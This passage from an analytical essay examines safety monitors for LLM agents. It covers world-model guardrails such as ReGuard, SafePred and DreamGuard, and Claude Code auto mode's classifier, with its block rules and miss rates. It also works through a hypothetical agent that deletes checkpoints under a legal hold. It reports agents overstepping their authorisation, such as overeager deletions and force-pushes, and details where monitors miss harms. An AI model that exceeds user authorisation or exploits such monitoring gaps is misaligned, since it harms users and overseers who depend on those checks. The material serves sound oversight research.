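where *ρ* controls how quickly the target shrinks with distance. If *ρ* is 2, the targets one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The network therefore learns to raise its score as the harm approaches. A call takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took more than seven seconds per call in the same tests.

### Learning from outcomes

The clearest evidence in favour of prediction comes from simulated driving. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model on what happened later in each simulation, instead of on judgements of whether each action looked safe. Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates a quantity from control theory:

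*V*(*z*) = max over π of [ min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ]

Here *z* is the guardrail's representation of the present situation, π is a way of acting from now on, and ℓ(*s*ₜ) is the margin, or distance from failure, at time *t*, which is negative once failure has occurred. *V* is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure. Suppose a car is 15 metres from an obstacle and needs 20 metres to steer around it. The present margin is 15 metres, but *V* is negative because every way of steering ends in a collision. A monitor that predicts only the next moment will raise the alarm too late.

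On the server, deleting the only copy of the checkpoints makes *V* negative at once, but moving the dataset doesn't, because somebody can still move it back before 2 a.m. A monitor that intervenes only when failure is about to become unavoidable would allow the move, and would then have to make sure the dataset is back in time.

In the driving experiment, a language model steered a car past obstacles using a written description of the scene. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 44.4 percent for a model trained on another language model's labels for individual actions and 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A guardrail with direct access to the simulated positions succeeded in 85.2 percent of runs. Pandya and colleagues also used that guardrail to label individual actions, and a model trained on those labels succeeded in 81.9 percent. Labels for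 individual actions can therefore be good training material if the labeler can predict how things will turn out.

The results in the other two settings were more modest. In a shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. When ReGuard advised a simulated driver, safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, but ReGuard's prompt contained the correct manoeuvre.

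ReGuard recognised only 56 percent of the driving actions from which its own recovery manoeuvres would fail. Pandya and colleagues point out that their method needs a reliable simulator and a fixed definition of failure. Distance to an obstacle and money left in a budget are easy to define, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a company is to breaking a legal hold.

SafePred and DreamGuard do very well on some benchmarks. On one desktop benchmark, SafePred raised a GPT-4o-based agent's policy compliance from 87 to 99 percent of tasks and its completion rate from 22 to 35 percent. However, these figures are weak evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the tasks as carrying long-term risk, and the agent already complied in 41 of those without a guardrail. A general safety prompt also brought compliance on the 44 tasks to 100 percent, but the agent then completed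 only one of them.

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 percent of unsafe cases on the benchmark that supplied its training data, but in 34.8 percent on a benchmark of security problems. Its false alarm rate was 3.7 percent on the first benchmark and between 9.8 and 29.4 percent on three others. Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred on the first benchmark, where it flagged 37.0 percent of unsafe cases and 44.4 percent of safe ones. Much of what such guardrails learn or are given is evidently specific to one set of tasks.

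### Giving the forecast a veto

These studies mostly measure how safely the whole system behaves, so they leave open whether the predictions are responsible for the result. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the steps between prediction and behavior. They tested four acting models under three arrangements. The agent either had no world model, could consult one whenever it chose, or had its actions checked by one before they ran. In this last and strictest arrangement, a gate blocked any action that the world model rated too risky. By default, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their consequences.

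The digital tasks came from the benchmark in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which covers areas such as finance, healthcare and office work. Each task has explicit rules about which tools and files the agent may use and what information it may share. The adherence score falls as the agent breaks more of these rules, and the completion score measures how much of the task it finishes. The household tasks came from *IS-Bench* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often an agent finishes a chore in a simulated home and also passes the safety checks.

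The table compares two conditions, no prediction and forced checking. The adherence and completion scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column is a percentage of household tasks.

| Acting model | Adherence | Completion | Safe success in the home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
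| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Forced checking raised adherence for all four models in the digital tasks, but GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less. In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly improved. Small differences may be noise, since Qwen3.5-27B's adherence without prediction ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 in three separate comparisons by Zhao and colleagues. Forced checking raised Qwen's adherence by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own predictions, but by only 2.7 or 3.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them.

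Letting agents choose whether to consult the world model did little for safety. Adherence in the digital tasks fell for two models and rose for two, by at most 3.4 points. The agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47 percent of these tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20 percent. In the home, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model.

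Forced checking also multiplied average token use by 6.3 on digital tasks, from about 135,000 to about 850,000, and by 3.2 on household tasks. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, checking a digital task would add about 72 cents. That would be worth paying for a plan that might destroy evidence, but not for one that compresses logs. A designer could save most of the money by simulating only plans with irreversible steps. DreamGuard's speed suggests that prediction need not take this much computation, although DreamGuard doesn't advise the agent on what to do instead.

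### Why accuracy can hide missed harms

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded tasks. Each predictor received the history up to some point and a candidate action, and had to predict whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. Counting the candidate as the first action, the predictions went as far as the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the home tasks. Several models had much lower recall (the share of real harms they caught) for later actions than for the first, though their accuracy (the share of all their answers that were right) stayed fairly stable.

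This can happen because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful. The numbers below are invented:

| | Harms caught | Harms missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the first action | 40 | 10 | 30 | 96% | 80% |
| Predicting the sixth action | 10 | 40 | 10 | 95% | 20% |
| Always answering "safe" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |

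From the first row to the second, the share of harms the predictor catches falls by three quarters, but its accuracy falls by only one point. It misses thirty more harms but raises twenty fewer false alarms, and accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. The last row shows that a program that doesn't use the actions at all can be just as accurate.

The decline was uneven. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict the environments agents work in, had fairly stable recall when it predicted the later action directly, and some household curves recovered at the third action. Predicting the intervening steps one at a time was not consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth action, it gave higher accuracy but lower recall than direct prediction, so a designer choosing by accuracy would have picked the method that missed more harms.

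Errors can build up over a long prediction. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and one mistake makes every later step wrong, it gets all six steps of a six-step prediction right about 74 percent of the time and all twenty steps of a twenty-step prediction right about 36 percent of the time. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, reports that models lose track of relevant past information during long simulations and handle rare preconditions poorly because their training data contains few examples of them.

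Other people's actions make prediction harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on the board game Diplomacy, among other settings. After five simulated steps, most models almost never predicted the exact state of the game. Errors grew fastest when the models did not have the other players' moves, though further training on such data reduced the problem. On the server, the people whose actions matter include the colleague who scheduled a job and anyone who might cancel it.

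Part of the decline in Zhao and colleagues' test occurred because the predictors saw one proposed action and had to guess what the agent would do next, as well as whether it would break a rule. A monitor that receives a whole plan can see the later steps, so its recall might hold up better, at least until the plan ends and events depend on what others do.

### Safe because nothing gets done

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by altering them. In one condition, they reversed each prediction, so the gate tended to block actions the world model predicted were safe and allow those it predicted were dangerous. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, adherence rose above its level with the correct predictions, to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, adherence was 100 and completion was 4.7.

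The likely explanation is that most actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of what the agent tries to do and leaves it few opportunities to break a rule. Liu and colleagues found that violations accumulate as a task goes on, so stopping early is enough to improve the score.

A safety score therefore means little without a measure of useful work. Liu and colleagues' overall score multiplies adherence by a weighted sum that consists mostly of completion. Multiplying average adherence by average completion gives Qwen3.5-27B about 64 out of 100 without prediction, 70 with forced checking and 12 with reversed predictions. For GLM-5.3-Flash, forced checking raises adherence by ten points but the product only from 55 to 58. The product is a crude measure because the right balance between adherence and completion depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

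In four other conditions, Zhao and colleagues removed, damaged or replaced the explanation that came with each prediction. When irrelevant text replaced it, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.6 on adherence and 71.9 on completion, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 with the original explanation. They take such results as evidence that safety gains need not come from using the predictions faithfully. But these four changes left the risk judgement intact, so the gate could still block dangerous actions. The result fits a simpler account, in which the gate provides most of the safety and the explanation helps the agent find an acceptable way to finish.

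### Failures of prediction, selection and use

A predictive guardrail can fail to predict a harmful event (a failure of prediction), predict the event but fail to recognise that it matters (a failure of selection), or recognise the harm and still let the action go ahead (a failure of use).

Low recall at long horizons probably reflects many failures of prediction, though the scores don't separate these from failures of selection. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed most of the uncertainty about the next step by replacing the world model with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in which they could run the proposed action and check the result. Adherence for Gemini-3.7-Flash rose to 82.4, ten points above its score with ordinary predictions. Adherence for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash fell slightly, so their main limitation was evidently something other than poor information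 about the next step. The sandbox covered only one action at a time, so it could not reveal harm that depended on later actions.

One household task shows a failure of use. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pouring and recommended switching off the strip, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation. The agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output included the fact that the strip was still live, but its risk score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour. The agent failed the task's safety check.

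Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similar trouble when the predictions were correct. They let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated environment. On average, six of the models did worse with this option than without it, and forcing them to use it lowered performance further. Many simulated repeatedly without making progress. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and current models may well use a simulator better.

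The frame problem most directly gives reason to expect failures of selection. It also gives reason to expect some failures of prediction, because a monitor cannot follow every indirect effect of an action (its ramifications) and may miss the chain that leads to harm. It gives no particular reason to expect failures of use, in which a monitor foresees the harm but does not act on it. None of Dennett's robots worked out that the bomb would come along with the wagon and then pulled the wagon out anyway. Better training or a stricter gate might fix failures of use without any progress on relevance.

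Most of these experiments did little to test whether monitors can select the consequences that matter, because people had already done much of the selecting. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's policies for each benchmark from the paper that introduced that benchmark. Pandya and colleagues reduced failure to a single number, and Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on steps that people had checked and labelled. Zhao and colleagues did vary what their predictors received. Full task rules could improve recall, which was often weak on household tasks when a predictor had only general safety advice or rules from other tasks. *IS-Bench* likewise names awareness of risks as the main bottleneck for household agents.

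*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) comes closer to the server example. It leaves the instructions for ordinary desktop tasks unchanged and puts the danger in the environment. In one task, the agent has to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history that now also contains entries it should keep. Without a monitor, the agent finished 17 of 45 tasks unsafely. With a monitor based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it still finished 15 unsafely, and the number it finished safely stayed at 28. So a monitor can miss a lot when it has to find the constraint for itself. This one judged each action without a separate world model, so we can't tell from the result how well prediction would have worked.

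A perfect simulation of tonight's clean-up would show that the folder run_0417 is gone, which the monitor could already tell from the delete command. Simulating further ahead would help only if the simulation included the lawsuit and ran until the day the court asks for the checkpoints. Someone would have to put the lawyer's email into the simulation at the start, and anyone who knew to do that could give the email directly to the monitor instead.

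## How far can designers decide in advance what a monitor looks at?

Designers can't foresee every fact like the lawyer's email, but they might narrow the monitor's question enough for a program to answer what remains. One monitor built this way is already in everyday use in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026 and made the default on most plans in August, a second language model called the classifier approves or blocks the commands instead.

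### How auto mode narrows the question

Fixed rules first sort the agent's actions into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search run without review, as do most commands the user has permitted in advance. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which records changes to the project. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to websites.

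The classifier's instructions tell it to work out what an action would really do, compare this with more than twenty block rules, check for exceptions, and then decide whether the user authorised the action. In the first stage it answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage favours blocking, a second stage reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning. A blocked agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

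| Part of the design | What Anthropic decided in advance | What the classifier no longer has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers | Only some kinds of action can do serious harm | Which of a session's actions to examine |
| Trust boundary | The project's own repository (its files and their history) is trusted, and everything else is external until the user lists it | Whether each new destination is safe |
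| Block rules | Effects matter if they destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, bypass review or affect other people | Which kinds of effect could change the verdict |
| Exceptions | Some actions match a block rule but are harmless, such as installing packages the project already lists | Whether a familiar alarm is a false one |
| Two stages | Most actions deserve one quick answer | When to stop thinking |

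The classifier still has to work out what a command does and whether the user agreed to it. Anthropic has a rule for one case where the classifier can't tell what a command does. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, the classifier blocks a command that deletes a folder identified only by a variable if the conversation doesn't show which folder the variable stands for. The agent can then repeat the command with the folder's actual name.

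Anthropic has kept revising its list of actions to block. By November the documentation listed more than forty kinds, including posting a comment that another program will treat as a command. On most projects a comment is harmless text, but on some it can change a company's servers, and a designer who thought only about what comments usually do would not have listed it. Anthropic has also dropped a March rule, quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), against sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone works from. By November, auto mode allowed this by default.

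### What the first measurements found

For its March article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

| | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces the false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The miss rate of 17 percent corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval for it:

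( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 52, *p* = 9/52 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much time each kind of error loses. With the losses and the share of bad plans from the earlier example, using the first stage alone would lose about 980 hours per 10,000 actions, and using both stages would lose about 380. If a miss lost more than about 780 hours instead of 200, the first stage alone would be better, at least until the agent reached its limit of twenty blocks and a person had to step in.

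The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions may matter more than their number. In each case, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains no harm that everybody overlooked. If one of the 10,000 ordinary actions had deleted files under a forgotten legal hold, the classifier's acceptance would have counted as correct.

The classifier did much worse in an independent test of deliberately ambiguous cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests covering four server-administration jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out leftover files. The user's goal was always clear, but the requests varied in how fully they specified which items to act on, how much the action would affect and how risky it was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed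 81.0 percent of those that went beyond the user's authorisation (95 percent interval, 73.8 to 87.4 percent). Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests used very different work. A request to free 200 GB on a shared server is more like their tasks than like ordinary coding.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), which doesn't authorise a force-push (a command that overwrites the shared history). The block rules covered the right effect, but the classifier misjudged which of the user's earlier remarks applied to it, and no list of dangerous effects can settle that. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

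Software practitioners' own accounts suggest why it is hard to infer what people consent to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permissions depended on the action's risk and scope, how well it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running. Repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue, so Salerno and colleagues advise against treating them as evidence of a stable preference.

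### Less context, then a few more facts

The classifier normally receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the commands. When Anthropic included those as well, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. One might have expected it to do better if, as Fodor held, any fact may turn out to matter. Anthropic suspects that a shorter text is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence on the verdict. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

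Anthropic later gave the classifier some additional facts, chosen by hand. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two of them. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's status, which shows whether there is any. Before the agent sends code to a destination, the classifier also checks whether that destination is public or private, because a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code to a public one.

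These changes support Fodor's claim that a decisive fact can lie outside whatever a designer chose to include, but not his pessimism about finding it, because the missing facts followed a pattern. Whenever a command discards work, it matters whether there is any work to lose, and once somebody noticed this, a single extra lookup was enough. The failed experiment with longer transcripts concerns a separate difficulty, which is that a model may have access to every fact in the session and still give the wrong ones too much weight.

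Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, separated the effect of more conversation from the effect of the right facts. Their example is the command "make clean", which usually deletes files that a program can regenerate. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their two workspaces it also removes the source code. They gave a language model 102 tasks in which a command like this destroyed something, and 102 matching tasks in which the same command was harmless.

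| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The command and its observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| The whole conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More conversation made the model more suspicious without helping it tell the twins apart. The researchers first ran each command in a sandbox and gave the model a short report of what had changed. With that report, the model did slightly worse when it also read the conversation, but the difference was only about seven tasks and may be due to chance.

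### The server plan under auto mode's rules

Suppose the agent on the server runs in auto mode with its default settings. The written rules indicate what should happen, but a language model applies them and may make mistakes.

The monitor should allow the logs to be compressed, since anyone can unpack them again, but it should block the deletion of the checkpoints. A default rule blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The researcher's request doesn't override that rule, because it asked for disk space without naming a folder, and Anthropic's configuration guide says that a general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise a specific destructive action.

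So the rules would catch one of the plan's two decisive effects, but for a reason unrelated to the legal hold. They would also block the deletion of a folder that nobody will ever need. Suppose the agent goes back to the researcher, who replies, "Yes, delete run_0417." The reply names both the action and the folder, as the rules require, so the classifier should now allow the deletion, even though neither it nor the researcher has seen the lawyer's email.

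Moving the dataset is less clear-cut. The classifier might apply the rules against modifying shared infrastructure if the conversation or the project's instructions describe the dataset as shared. If the dataset is in the agent's working folder, the exception for local file operations probably covers the move. Nothing in the classifier's input mentions the job at 2 a.m., and even if the agent had looked at the job scheduler, the classifier would not receive the scheduler's output. With the default rules, the classifier would therefore probably miss the colleague's job.

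An administrator could close both gaps. The configuration guide has an entry for data retention, where a company could write that Alder's files are under a legal hold. A separate list contains unconditional blocks, which the user's consent cannot override. The classifier would still need information linking run_0417 to Alder, perhaps from the project's instruction file. The company could instead attach a small program that checks the register of holds before the agent deletes a folder and checks the scheduler before it moves one. These steps are easy, but someone has to think of them before the agent deletes the folder.

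Willison would rather rely on a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules than on a language model's judgment. A sandbox that kept the agent out of the checkpoint folder would have preserved the evidence even if nobody had thought about lawsuits. But it would also have stopped the agent from deleting any old checkpoints, including those nobody needed, and so from freeing most of the space.

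Users could write the rules themselves, but they may not want to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. This group stopped about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with about 60 percent for people who were asked to approve each action and 54 percent for an automated reviewer. Participants in the rule-writing group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

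### How well people do the same job

Anthropic's August article compares the classifier with the people it replaces. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Willison points out that it still failed to block 11 percent.

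| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Having a tired person check what the classifier allows would probably add little, because testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught only 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

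These figures call for caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the study itself. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study mostly measures whether people read a prompt at all, not how well anyone finds a harm that depends on a fact in somebody's mailbox. The article doesn't give either side's false alarm rate in this study, which matters because a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

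Yan's participants did much better than 13.6 percent when they approved actions individually. More than a third of the actions they saw were excessive, which gave them reason to stay alert, and the prompts described the actions in ordinary language. There is a similar contrast in Anthropic's own records, where Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people evidently read the plans. A company might therefore do well to show people the plan and have a program check the individual commands.

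Other research suggests that inattention is only part of the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Even a close look may not help if the approval prompt leaves out the relevant fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 31 incident reports in which the prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effects on files.

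People who investigate can still check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did run tests and look at the results, but they could still miss a defect that caused no visible error, because none of their checks was the one that would have revealed it. They were about equally confident on tasks where they found defects and tasks where they didn't. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

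### Two standards for a monitor

One could require a monitor to find every relevant consequence, or only to do better than the reviewer it replaces.

Fodor's argument applies to the standard that a monitor must find everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a practical reason why testing can't show that a monitor meets this standard: designers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures. Auto mode falls short of the standard by Anthropic's own figures, and so do the people in all these studies. The standard is still useful for narrow work, such as tidying a folder of scratch data, but a company that applied it to general-purpose agents would have to reject every monitor, including human reviewers.

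Anthropic used the comparative standard when it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This comparison can be measured, but the result depends on the user. Auto mode is much safer than a user who approves nearly everything. But in Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer did slightly worse than people who judged each action. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

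Even with a lower miss rate, harm could increase if agents did more work. In the August study, testers let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the classifier, so an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many before the classifier's advantage disappeared. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more sets of changes, which is far from enough to cancel that advantage. The gap in Yan's experiment was so small that extra work could easily outweigh it.

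The severity of the misses matters too. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

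The comparative standard misses failures that a monitor shares with the person it replaced. In the legal hold case, the researcher would have approved the deletion, so a monitor that approves it has done no worse, but the company has still destroyed evidence. The company needs to know how often the agent, the monitor and the people around them all fail together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring this by planting flaws and counting how many neither the monitors nor the staff find. On the server, the company could place a dummy project under a legal hold, ask an agent to free space, and see whether anything stops it from deleting the project.
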